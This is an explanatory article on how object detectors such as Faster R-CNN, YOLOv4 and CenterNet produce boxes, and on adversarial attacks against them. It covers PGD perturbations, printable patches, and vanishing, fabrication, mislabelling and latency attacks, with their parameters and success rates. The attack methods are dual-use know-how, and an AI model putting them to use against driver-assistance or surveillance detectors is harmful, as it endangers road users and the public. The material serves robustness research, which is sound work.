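# One-stage and anchor-free object detectors (YOLO, CenterNet) and their robustness to adversarial attacks

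## What an object detector outputs and what counts as an attack on it

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain known kinds in an image, drawing a box around each and naming its class, such as person, car or stop sign. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots rely on object detectors, which are now almost always neural networks. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify and refine each one. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family predict boxes and classes for the whole image in a single pass. Many detectors of both types start from anchor boxes, preset shapes that the network adjusts to fit an object, while anchor-free detectors such as CenterNet predict boxes from points.

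Small or local changes to an image can make any of these detectors miss objects, misclassify them or report objects that aren't there. The main question is how much of this weakness comes from how a particular design produces boxes, and how much comes from the networks and training that all the designs share.

### From pixels to labelled boxes

For each object it finds, a detector returns a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Behind this short list lies a much longer one. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, write each of the many candidates that the network predicts as

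$$\hat{o}_i = (\hat{b}^x_i, \hat{b}^y_i, \hat{b}^w_i, \hat{b}^h_i, \hat{C}_i, \hat{p}_i)$$

The first four numbers give the centre, width and height of the box. $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness, the probability that the box contains any object, and $\hat{p}_i$ is a list of probabilities, one per class. The confidence for class $c$ is the product $\hat{C}_i\,\hat{p}^c_i$, so a candidate with objectness 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "person" scores 0.72. Some detectors have no separate objectness and use the class score alone. The detector discards every candidate whose highest score falls below a confidence threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then deletes boxes that heavily overlap a higher-scoring one. An object can therefore disappear from the output even if the network places an accurate box around it, because the box's score is below the threshold.

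*YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) sets out the standard names for the parts of a detector network. The backbone extracts features from the image. It is usually an image-classification network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The head turns features into boxes and scores, and is where one-stage and two-stage designs differ, as do anchor-based and anchor-free ones. Many detectors also have a neck between the backbone and the head, a set of layers that combines features from different depths of the backbone. The same backbone can be used with very different heads. For example, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of backbone, ResNet-50, in the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the anchor-free FCOS and the transformer-based DETR.

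### Scoring the boxes

To decide whether a predicted box is correct, evaluators compute its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. This is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box were 50 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33. Under the most common threshold, 0.5, the first prediction is a true positive. The second is a false positive, and if no other box matches the object, the object also counts as a false negative.

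Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a photograph shows ten people and a detector returns eight boxes, six of them correct, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which can raise recall but tends to lower precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is usually the mean of AP over all classes.

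Conventions for computing average precision differ. The PASCAL VOC dataset samples the precision-recall curve at 11 levels of recall and the COCO dataset at 101, according to *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (2020). COCO's main score also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which changes the results considerably. On COCO, YOLOv4 scores 65.7% at the 0.5 threshold and 43.5% on the average. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, reserve the name mAP for the average over thresholds, whereas Winter and colleagues use it for the mean over classes at 0.5.

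Detectors also differ in their accuracy on clean images, so it helps to express the damage as a relative drop, which is the fall in mAP as a percentage of the clean-image mAP. A fall from 80 to 60 is a relative drop of 25%, while the same 20-point fall from 50 to 30 is a relative drop of 40%.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Winter and colleagues state the general objective as

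$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, \theta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct answer and $\delta$ the perturbation, which must come from an allowed set $\Delta$. $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a detector, it is typically the sum of separate terms for objectness, box position and class. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a family of attacks of the same name and describes them as training in reverse. Training adjusts the weights while holding the images fixed, whereas the attack adjusts the image while holding the weights fixed.

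The standard way of doing this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of that gradient and moves each pixel by a small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has left the allowed set, and the cycle repeats. The TOG experiments used ten iterations with a step of 0.008 and limited each pixel's total change to 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 255 levels in an ordinary digital image.

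Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their models classified handwritten digits and very small photographs, whereas a detector's loss has several competing parts, so the conjecture extends to detectors only by analogy.

The TOG limit is an example of a norm-bounded perturbation, which may touch every pixel but must keep each change small:

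$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon\}$$

A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only inside a small region. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, write the patched image as $x \odot (1 - M) + \xi \odot M$, where the mask $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and $\xi$ is the patch. Anyone can print a patch and wear it or stick it on a sign, but it is much harder to apply a faint pattern across a whole camera image. Winter and colleagues left patches out of their benchmark because a limit on how much pixels change can't be converted into a limit on area.

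PGD needs the gradient, and therefore the weights. An attack computed with full access to the target is a white-box attack, while a transfer attack is computed on a different model in the hope that the target has the same weakness. Transfer attacks can be much less effective. Chow and colleagues cut the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector from 83.43 to 0.56 with a white-box attack, but the same altered images cut the mAP of SSD300, another one-stage detector, only from 76.11 to 72.70.

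An attack can lose much of its effect even when it is transferred between two implementations of the same design. When Winter and colleagues computed the attack on the YOLOv3 implementation that comes with TOG, mAP fell from 78.72 to 1.88, a relative drop of 98%. On a second implementation of YOLOv3, it fell from 75.84 to 59.47, a relative drop of 22%. A strong white-box result is therefore more direct evidence about the weights attacked than about the design.

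Most attacks are image-specific, meaning that the attacker runs a new optimisation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker learns in advance and can add to any image. It takes less computation to use but is generally weaker. On YOLOv3, Chow and colleagues found that image-specific perturbations reduced mAP to 0.31, while a universal perturbation learned from 12,800 training images reduced it to 14.16. They call the universal attack black-box because applying it requires no access to the detector. However, learning the perturbation required the victim's gradients, so the 14.16 is a white-box figure in the sense above.

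### Four things an attack can do

A vanishing attack hides objects from the detector. The TOG version follows the gradient towards an output with no objects. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches trained on YOLOv9 cut mAP to 6.95% on INRIA, a set of photographs of people, and that the boxes around the patch wearers disappear.

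A fabrication attack makes the detector report objects that are not there. Chow and colleagues formulate it as the vanishing attack with one sign flipped. It changes the pixels to push the detector's output away from "no objects here", so the detector reports many false boxes.

A mislabelling attack changes an object's predicted class but keeps its box. In one TOG demonstration, the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella, while other objects in the scene keep their correct labels.

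Latency attacks aim to slow a detector down. PhantomSponges (Shapira et al., 2023) is a universal perturbation that makes a YOLO detector produce many candidates for non-existent objects, so that NMS takes longer. It is designed to preserve the real detections, since a real-time system can fail by responding late even when its boxes are correct.

Some attacks increase the detector's loss without targeting a particular kind of error, so the errors vary from image to image. When Chow and colleagues ran such an attack on Faster R-CNN, the detector missed two cats in one photograph and reported nonexistent objects in others.

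### When an attack counts as a success

A detector outputs a list of labelled boxes, so an attack can change some detections and leave others intact, whereas an attack on an image classifier either changes the image's single label or does not. Chow and colleagues therefore defined "attack success rate" separately for three kinds of attack. For vanishing, it is the share of originally detected objects that no box in the attacked image sufficiently overlaps. For mislabelling, it is the share of those objects that keep their box but take on the attacker's chosen class. For fabrication, it is the share of images in which the number of boxes increases, so an image that loses one real object and gains one false one counts as a failed attack.

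Other papers use different criteria for success. *DisPatch* (2025), a study of patch defences, follows an earlier benchmark in counting a fabrication patch as successful if it produces a single wrong box with confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of just 0.1 with the patch. For EBAD, a mislabelling attack in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, to count as successful, the wrong label must appear on a box with an IoU above 0.3. Success rates measured under different criteria are therefore not directly comparable.

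A fall in mAP can be a misleading measure of an attack's effect. Cao and colleagues show photographs in which a patch drives mAP almost to zero although no person goes completely undetected. The patch splits a good box into several smaller ones or shrinks it to the upper body, and none of the resulting boxes reaches an IoU of 0.5. They argue that a car would still brake for a partly detected pedestrian. They therefore propose a stricter test for each person, under which the attack succeeds only if no predicted box touches that person at all.

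The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Cao and colleagues tested patches from an earlier method, T-SEA, on YOLOv3. The detector's mAP was 32.22 with a patch trained on YOLOv2 and 54.19 with one trained on Faster R-CNN, so the YOLOv2 patch looks far stronger. Under the stricter test, however, the YOLOv2 patch succeeded on 36.16% of images and the Faster R-CNN patch on 42.28%. The stricter test also favours the attacker in crowded scenes, because it counts an image as a success if even one person in it vanishes.

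The same problem arises with backdoors, which an attacker plants during training. *BadDet+* (2026) re-examines an attack that left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of only 3.75 and finds that the attack had a 44.35% success rate at making objects disappear.

Winter and colleagues try to separate the kinds of damage an attack does. Alongside mAP, they report how well a detector locates objects when class is ignored, and what share of the real objects it both finds and labels correctly. When they attacked YOLOv3 with EBAD, mAP fell by 74.5% in relative terms, correct labelling by 51.0% and localisation by 19.5%, all on the same images. The detector still found most of the objects but often mislabelled them.

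Papers don't even measure attack strength the same way. In EBAD, $\epsilon$ limits the total change to a pixel, while in CAA, another mislabelling attack, it limits the change at each step. A third attack, OSFD, produces changes of 7 brightness levels when its $\epsilon$ is 5. Nguyen and colleagues add that papers test on full datasets, subsets or private images, and allow attackers different numbers of queries to the target.

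The most informative comparisons are therefore those in which one team ran the same attack, at the same strength, on several detectors. Chow and colleagues provide an early example, with mixed evidence on whether a detector's design affects its robustness. Two of the attacks they studied, DAG and RAP, disrupt the part of Faster R-CNN that proposes regions, so an attacker cannot compute them on a one-stage detector, which has no such part. TOG, which requires only a loss to differentiate, reduced mAP on PASCAL VOC to below 3 for all five one-stage and two-stage detectors they tried.

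## How Faster R-CNN and YOLOv4 find objects with anchor boxes

The steps a detector uses to turn pixels into boxes determine what an attacker can target. In both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv4, a backbone reduces the image to a coarse grid of features, and the network scores and adjusts several anchor boxes at each grid position. Faster R-CNN then selects a few hundred of these boxes and processes each one again before assigning it a class. YOLOv4 assigns class scores to all its boxes at once, without a second stage.

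A convolutional network produces the same number of outputs at every grid position, however many objects the image contains. Anchor boxes assign each output to objects of a particular shape and location, such as tall, narrow objects near a certain point. The network then only has to predict how far the real object differs from the preset box and how likely it is that an object is present.

### How Faster R-CNN proposes regions

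Earlier detectors in the same family got their proposals from a separate algorithm, often Selective Search, which merges neighbouring patches of pixels into possible objects. Selective Search took about 1.5 seconds per image. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with a small neural network, the region proposal network (RPN). The RPN shares backbone features with the classifier, so it adds only about 10 milliseconds.

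VGG-16, the backbone in the main experiments, shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16, so a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high becomes a feature map of about 60 × 40 positions. The RPN slides a 3 × 3 window over this map. At each position, it condenses the features in the window into 512 numbers and uses them to compute an objectness score and four box corrections for each of nine anchors. The anchors have areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels, each in three shapes: square, twice as wide as tall, and twice as tall as wide. The RPN uses the same weights at every position, so when an object moves across the image, its proposals move with it.

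If an anchor has its centre at $(x_a, y_a)$, width $w_a$ and height $h_a$, the four corrections $t_x, t_y, t_w, t_h$ turn it into the box

$$x = x_a + t_x w_a, \quad y = y_a + t_y h_a, \quad w = w_a e^{t_w}, \quad h = h_a e^{t_h}$$

Suppose a person stands near the point (400, 300) and the RPN adjusts the 256-pixel square anchor centred there. With corrections of 0.1, 0, −0.5 and 0.2, the centre moves 26 pixels to the right, the width shrinks to 155 pixels and the height grows to 313. The square anchor has become a plausible box for a standing person.

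With nine anchors per position, the photograph has 60 × 40 × 9 = 21,600 anchors. Many of the adjusted boxes cover the same object, so Faster R-CNN runs NMS on them, using their objectness scores and an IoU threshold of 0.7, which leaves about 2,000 proposals. At test time, the detector passes only the 300 with the highest objectness to the second stage. If none of those 300 boxes is suitable for an object, the second stage can't detect it correctly.

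Ren and colleagues tested how much each part of the RPN contributes by changing the proposals given to an already trained second stage. They used a smaller backbone and the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. mAP was 56.8% with the top 300 proposals and 55.1% with the top 100. When they removed the objectness scores and picked 100 proposals at random, mAP fell to 44.6%, but 1,000 random proposals brought it back to 55.8%. Objectness therefore matters most when few proposals reach the second stage. The corrections also matter, since using 300 unadjusted anchors as proposals lowered mAP from 56.8% to 52.1%.

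### Cropping features instead of pixels

The second stage comes from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), an earlier detector designed to avoid repeated computation. Its predecessor, R-CNN, cut each proposed region out of the image and ran a network on every crop, which took 47 seconds per image with VGG-16. Fast R-CNN runs the convolutional layers once on the full image and takes its crops from the resulting feature map.

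Region of interest (RoI) pooling takes these crops. It turns a proposal of any size into a grid of fixed size, 7 × 7 for VGG-16, so the layers that follow always receive the same number of values. For example, a proposal 336 pixels wide and 224 high covers 21 × 14 positions on the feature map. RoI pooling divides this window into 49 sub-windows of 3 × 2 positions and keeps the largest value in each, separately for every feature channel.

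When a detector crops features instead of pixels, the crop carries information from outside the proposed box, because each value in the feature map depends on a wide area of the image around its position. Girshick notes that the receptive field of a region often spans the entire image. Changing pixels outside a proposal can therefore alter its class score. In R-CNN, which crops pixels, those outside the crop had no influence on a region's classification once the region was chosen.

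RoI pooling also affects the gradient that an attacker follows. Each pooled value is the largest feature in its sub-window, and only that feature receives any gradient. Ren and colleagues' training procedure also treats the proposal coordinates as fixed when it trains the second stage. An attacker who differentiates the second stage in the same way gets a gradient for changing the contents of a crop, but not for shifting it. To move or remove proposals, the attack needs an additional loss on the RPN's outputs.

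After RoI pooling, fully connected layers compute a probability for each class and one for "background", meaning no object. These probabilities sum to one, so a rise in the background probability lowers the others. The same layers also produce four box corrections for each class, so with the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, each proposal gets 21 probabilities and 80 corrections. Finally, the detector runs NMS again, one class at a time.

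Faster R-CNN uses the RPN's objectness score to choose which proposals reach the second stage, but the confidence of a final detection is the class probability alone. The detector has stayed in use for a decade. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still lists it as a leading choice for high-accuracy detection in driving, medical imaging and video surveillance.

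### How YOLOv4 predicts boxes in one pass

YOLOv4 resizes the same photograph to a square, for example 416 × 416 or 608 × 608 pixels. Its backbone is CSPDarknet53, a network in which some of the features bypass each block of layers and rejoin the rest afterwards. Bochkovskiy and colleagues also considered CSPResNeXt50, which classified ImageNet photographs more accurately, but they chose CSPDarknet53 because it was better at detecting objects on COCO.

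A spatial pyramid pooling block sits on top of the backbone. At every position in the coarsest feature map, it finds the largest value within windows of 5 × 5, 9 × 9 and 13 × 13 positions, then stacks the three results with the original map. The output has the same width and height, but each position also carries information from a wider area. For a 416-pixel image, the map is 13 × 13, so the largest window covers all of it when centered on the middle position. In an earlier test on YOLOv3, the block raised AP at the 0.5 IoU threshold by 2.7 points and computation by 0.5%.

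The rest of the neck is a path aggregation network. The backbone's deep layers produce coarse maps with more information about what an object is, while earlier layers preserve finer detail about where it is. The network first passes information from the coarse maps to the fine ones, then back. All three output grids therefore use features from several depths, and a disturbance in the backbone can reach all of them.

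Bochkovskiy and colleagues kept the basic design of YOLOv3's head in YOLOv4. For a 416 × 416-pixel image, the head uses three grids of 52 × 52, 26 × 26 and 13 × 13 cells, according to the description of YOLOv3 in *YOLO-based Object Detection in Industry 4.0 Fischertechnik Model Environment* (2023). The cells are 8, 16 and 32 pixels on a side, respectively. The finest grid handles the smallest anchors and the coarsest grid the largest. Each cell has three anchors, and for each anchor the head predicts four box numbers, one objectness score and, on COCO, 80 class scores, for a total of 85 numbers per anchor and 255 per cell.

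Ren and colleagues picked their anchor shapes by hand. The YOLO family has derived them from data since its second version, described in *YOLO9000* (2016). That version uses k-means clustering to group the true boxes in the training set by shape, with overlap as the measure of similarity, and takes the centre of each group as an anchor. Five clustered shapes matched the true boxes about as well as nine hand-picked ones, with an average IoU of 61.0% against 60.9%. On COCO, *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) used nine clusters, which gave anchors from 10 × 13 to 373 × 326 pixels.

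Arani, Gowda and colleagues (2022) compared eight detection heads in *A Comprehensive Study of Real-Time Object Detection Networks Across Multiple Domains* and found that anchor sizes affected predictions in ways that were hard to foresee. They concluded that anchor-based detectors are difficult to adapt to new datasets. Several later YOLO versions do not use anchors.

### From the network's numbers to a box

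The YOLOv3 head, which YOLOv4 reuses with one change, turns the raw outputs into a box with these formulas:

$$b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x, \quad b_y = \sigma(t_y) + c_y, \quad b_w = p_w e^{t_w}, \quad b_h = p_h e^{t_h}$$

Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the top-left corner of the cell, counted in cells from the corner of the image, and $p_w$ and $p_h$ are the width and height of the anchor. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

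A person's box might be 60 pixels wide and 150 high, with its centre at (196, 220) in the 416-pixel image. On the 26 × 26 grid, the centre lies 196/16 = 12.25 cells across and 220/16 = 13.75 cells down, so it belongs to cell (12, 13). To place the centre exactly, the network must output $t_x \approx -1.10$ and $t_y \approx 1.10$, so that $\sigma(t_x) = 0.25$ and $\sigma(t_y) = 0.75$. If it uses the 59 × 119 anchor, it must also output $t_w \approx 0.02$ and $t_h \approx 0.23$ to stretch the anchor to the size of the box.

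The sigmoid keeps the centre of each box inside its own cell. In Faster R-CNN, $t_x = 1$ moves an anchor sideways by its full width, and nothing limits the shift. *YOLO9000* reports that this lack of a limit made early training unstable, since any position could predict a box anywhere in the image. Together with clustered anchors, restricting the centre improved accuracy by almost 5% over a YOLO version with ordinary anchor boxes. Redmon and Farhadi later tried unrestricted offsets again and found that they made the model less stable.

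The restriction also ties each YOLO candidate more closely to one place. In the example, only one cell on each grid can centre a box at exactly (196, 220), so only nine candidates across the three grids can do so. Candidates in neighbouring cells can still produce boxes that overlap the person well, but their centres will be slightly off.

The formula makes it hard to predict centres at or near the borders between cells. A sigmoid only approaches 0 and 1, so a centre exactly on a border would need an infinite $t_x$, and even a centre 1% of a cell away needs a value of about ±4.6. YOLOv4 multiplies the sigmoid by a factor slightly above 1, so a moderate $t_x$ can place a centre on the border.

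YOLOv4 multiplies objectness by class probability to get the final confidence, as the first YOLO version did. A candidate box with an objectness of 0.1 therefore can't have a confidence above 0.1 for any of the 80 classes. In *You Only Look Once* (2015), the box confidence reflected both the chance that an object was present and the expected overlap with its true box. YOLOv3 simplified the target to 1 for the anchor that best matches an object. It also uses an independent yes-or-no classifier for each class, so "woman" and "person" can both score highly on the same box.

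### Counting the candidates

The grid sizes fix the number of candidates before YOLOv4 receives any pixels. For a 416-pixel input it is

$$3 \times (52^2 + 26^2 + 13^2) = 3 \times 3{,}549 = 10{,}647$$

For a 608 × 608-pixel input, YOLOv4 uses grids of 76 × 76, 38 × 38 and 19 × 19 cells. With three anchor boxes per cell, the 7,581 cells give 22,743 anchor boxes.

At the larger size, YOLOv4 starts with about as many boxes as Faster R-CNN, which has roughly 20,000 anchors for a 1,000 × 600 image. Faster R-CNN then gives class scores to at most 300 proposals, about 1.4% of its anchors, whereas YOLOv4 gives them to all 22,743 candidates before the confidence threshold and NMS reduce these to a short list.

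Other one-stage detectors use anchors in the same general way. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector of the same name that predicts from six feature maps of decreasing size, with four or six anchors at each position. Liu and colleagues call these anchors default boxes. SSD uses 8,732 of them for a 300-pixel image and 24,564 for a 512-pixel image. They describe SSD as very similar to the RPN, except that it scores every object class at once instead of passing regions to another classifier. On the same type of graphics card, SSD processed 46 images per second at the 300-pixel size and Faster R-CNN processed 7. They credit most of the speed gain to removing proposals and the cropping step that follows them.

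RetinaNet uses far more anchors, about 100,000 per image. It places nine at each position of five feature maps (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017, *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*). Neither SSD nor RetinaNet has a separate objectness score. SSD includes a background class, as the second stage of Faster R-CNN does. RetinaNet scores each class independently and treats a box as background if all the scores are low.

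More anchors improve accuracy only up to a point. A RetinaNet model reached an AP of 30.3 on COCO with a single square anchor per position and 34.0 with nine anchors, but Lin and colleagues found no further gain beyond six to nine. In Faster R-CNN, using a single anchor per position lowered mAP on PASCAL VOC from 69.9% to between 65.8% and 66.7%, depending on the anchor's size. Both detectors get much of their accuracy from adjusting the preset anchor shapes.

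### Which anchors learn to respond to an object

In a training image, the true box around an object overlaps many anchors, so each detector needs a rule for which anchors match it. The network learns to give matching anchors a high score and a corrected box, and to give low scores to anchors that match nothing. The rule therefore influences how many anchors score highly on the same object, and so how many scores an attacker must lower to hide it.

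In Faster R-CNN, an anchor matches an object if their IoU exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor overlaps the object more. Anchors whose IoU with every object is below 0.3 count as background, and training ignores those in between. Suppose an object is 256 pixels square and coincides with one of the anchors. Anchors of the same size and shape are spaced 16 pixels apart. One 32 pixels to the side still has an IoU of 0.78 with the object, while one 48 pixels to the side has only 0.68. Counting in all directions, 13 anchors pass the threshold, so the RPN learns to give 13 boxes high scores for this one object.

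For the second stage, Girshick uses a looser rule that counts a proposal as an example of an object if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The earlier round of NMS deletes a proposal only if its IoU with a better one is above 0.7, so several can survive around the same object. The second stage may then recognise the object in each of them, and the final round of NMS has to remove the extra boxes.

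SSD matches each object to its best anchor and to every other anchor with an IoU above 0.5. Liu and colleagues explain that this lets the network score several overlapping boxes highly, so it doesn't have to learn to pick the single best one. RetinaNet also uses a matching threshold of 0.5, and it treats anchors with an IoU below 0.4 as background.

YOLOv3 is much stricter and assigns each object to one anchor in one cell. Only this anchor learns the object's class and box. The 60 × 150 person in the earlier example goes to the 59 × 119 anchor, which has an IoU of 0.78 with the person when the two share a centre. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) explains that the remaining anchors receive only an objectness loss, which teaches them to predict "no object". Redmon and Farhadi exempt anchors from this loss if they overlap an object by more than 0.5 without being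 the best match. Training therefore doesn't lower these anchors' scores, and they may also respond to the object.

YOLOv4 relaxes the rule and accepts several anchors for the same object. Bochkovskiy and colleagues set the IoU threshold at 0.213, a value they found with an automated search. With YOLOv3's nine anchors and a shared centre, four would now match the person:

- 59 × 119, with an IoU of 0.78
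- 116 × 90, with 0.38
- 62 × 45, with 0.30
- 156 × 198, with 0.29

Two of these belong to the 26 × 26 grid and two to the 13 × 13 grid, so the object now has trained candidates at two scales.

The effect of this change on accuracy depends on what other changes accompany it. When Bochkovskiy and colleagues added only the looser matching rule to a baseline detector, AP on COCO fell from 38.0% to 36.9%. Adding only the wider sigmoid lowered it to 37.7%. But in a detector with their other training improvements, AP was 42.4% with both changes and 36.1% without them. They did not remove the two separately there, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the extra anchors.

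The matching rule also affects attacks that maximise the ordinary training loss. YOLOv3 computes the class and box terms for each object from a single anchor, so the attack's gradient for those terms comes only from that anchor. An attacker can avoid this limit by using a different loss, such as one that lowers the objectness of every candidate.

Under all these rules, the great majority of anchors match no object. Lin and colleagues cite about 1,000 background anchors for each matching one and argue that this imbalance was the main reason one-stage detectors had been less accurate than two-stage detectors. The RPN avoids the problem by training on a random sample of 256 anchors per image, of which up to half are matches. SSD keeps only the background anchors with the highest loss, at most three for every match.

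RetinaNet trains on all of its anchors but changes the loss. If $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, the focal loss is

$$FL(p_t) = -(1 - p_t)^\gamma \log(p_t)$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an anchor that the network classifies correctly with a probability of 0.9 contributes one-hundredth as much as it would under the usual loss, $-\log(p_t)$. Training then concentrates on the anchors the network still gets wrong. In otherwise identical models, the change raised AP from 31.1 to 34.0. But when Redmon and Farhadi tried the focal loss in YOLOv3, mAP dropped by about 2 points. They suspected that the separate objectness score already dealt with the imbalance, but weren't sure.

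### The parts side by side

The table describes each detector as first published. Later versions often add parts, such as a feature pyramid in Faster R-CNN.

| Part | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv4 | SSD | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proposal stage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anchors per position | 9 | 3 | 4 or 6 | 9 |
| Anchors per image | About 20,000 | 10,647 (416 pixels) or 22,743 (608 pixels) | 8,732 (300 pixels) or 24,564 (512 pixels) | About 100,000 |
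| Boxes that receive class scores | Up to 300 | All | All | All |
| Feature maps used for prediction | 1 | 3 | 6 (300-pixel version) | 5 |
| Neck | None | Spatial pyramid pooling and path aggregation | None | Feature pyramid |
| RoI pooling | Yes | No | No | No |
| Objectness score | In the RPN only | Yes, part of the final score | No | No |
| Background class | In the second stage | No | Yes | No |
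| IoU at which an anchor matches an object | Above 0.7, or the best match | Above 0.213 | Above 0.5, or the best match | 0.5 or more |
| NMS | On proposals and on final boxes | On final boxes | On final boxes | On final boxes |

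## How CenterNet and later YOLO versions find objects without anchor boxes

An anchor-free detector has no preset box to adjust, so it predicts a box's full size from the image features at a point. CenterNet does this at one point per object, the centre. FCOS and recent YOLO versions do it at many points inside the object, and the newest YOLO versions can also train a single point per object. The number of points affects how many high scores each object produces and how the detector removes the extra ones.

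### CenterNet's heatmap and training targets

Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Objects as Points*, treat detection as a search for object centres. Their detector, CenterNet, turns an image into a heatmap, a grid of scores between 0 and 1 with one layer for each class. Each cell covers 4 × 4 pixels (a stride of 4), so a 512 × 512 image produces a 128 × 128 heatmap. YOLOv4's finest grid has a stride of 8. Zhou and colleagues argue that CenterNet's finer grid removes the need for several anchors at each position.

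At every cell, the network predicts 80 class scores for COCO, two corrections to the centre's position, and the object's width and height. It does not predict an objectness score.

Suppose a training image contains a person whose box is 80 pixels wide and 200 high, with its centre at (161.2, 242.4). Dividing the centre by 4 gives (40.3, 60.6), which falls in cell (40, 60). In the "person" layer, the target for this cell is 1. The targets for the cells around it follow a Gaussian curve:

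$$Y = e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $r$ is the distance in cells from the centre cell, and $\sigma$ grows with the size of the object. Where the curves of two people overlap, the target is the larger of the two values.

CenterNet takes its rule for $\sigma$ from an earlier detector, *CornerNet* (Law and Deng, 2018). $\sigma$ is a third of the furthest distance the corners of a box can move while the box still has an IoU of at least 0.3 with the true one. For the person in the example, the distance is between 6 and 7 cells, so $\sigma$ is about 2. The target is then 0.88 one cell from the centre, 0.32 three cells away and 0.01 six cells away.

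The heatmap loss also comes from CornerNet and adapts RetinaNet's focal loss. It has one penalty for centre cells and another for all other cells:

$$\ell_{\text{centre}} = -(1-s)^2\log s, \qquad \ell_{\text{other}} = -(1-Y)^4\,s^2\log(1-s)$$

Here $s$ is the network's predicted score for a cell, and $Y$ is the cell's target. CenterNet adds up the penalties over all cells and classes and divides the total by the number of objects. Only the centre cell is a positive example. All other cells are negative, but the factor $(1-Y)^4$ reduces the penalty for high scores near the centre. The penalty is about 0.02% of its full value one cell away, 21% three cells away and 96% six cells away. Because high scores right next to the centre are barely penalised, a detected object usually appears in the heatmap as a peak surrounded by other high scores. *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors*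 (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that targets these neighbouring cells as well as the peak.

The position correction, or offset, makes up for rounding the centre down to a whole cell. Without it, the box could be off by almost 4 pixels in each direction, which matters most for small objects. In the example, the offset target is (0.3, 0.6) and the size target is (20, 50), the person's width and height in heatmap cells. The paper calls these sizes "raw pixel coordinates", but its box formula adds them to heatmap coordinates, so they must be in the same units.

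The offset and size losses are the absolute errors in the predicted offsets and sizes, computed only at centre cells. In the total loss, the size term has a weight of 0.1 and the offset term a weight of 1. An attack that raises this loss gets a gradient for box size from one cell per object, much as in YOLOv3, and a gradient for the heatmap from every cell and every class.

### From a peak to a box

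To detect objects in a new image, CenterNet keeps each heatmap cell that scores at least as high as its eight neighbours in the same layer. A standard network operation, 3 × 3 max pooling, does this for the whole heatmap at once. CenterNet then selects the 100 highest of these peaks and uses each peak's score as the confidence of the detection.

Suppose the "person" layer has a peak at cell (40, 60), where the network predicts an offset of (0.3, 0.6) and a size of (20, 50). The offset moves the centre to (40.3, 60.6). The box extends 10 cells to each side of the centre and 25 cells above and below it, so it runs from (30.3, 35.6) to (50.3, 85.6) on the heatmap. Multiplying by 4 gives a box from (121.2, 142.4) to (201.2, 342.4) in pixels, which is the person's true box.

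The peak test replaces NMS, but it compares only the scores of neighbouring cells, whereas NMS compares boxes. If the heatmap had two peaks three cells apart on the same person, CenterNet would report both, even if their boxes were nearly identical.

CenterNet rarely produces duplicate detections on ordinary images. When Zhou and colleagues added NMS, AP on COCO rose from 39.2% to 39.7% with the DLA-34 backbone and stayed at 42.2% with the larger Hourglass-104. These tests used clean images, so an attacker might still be able to create extra peaks. CenterNet still uses NMS when it combines results from several resized copies of an image.

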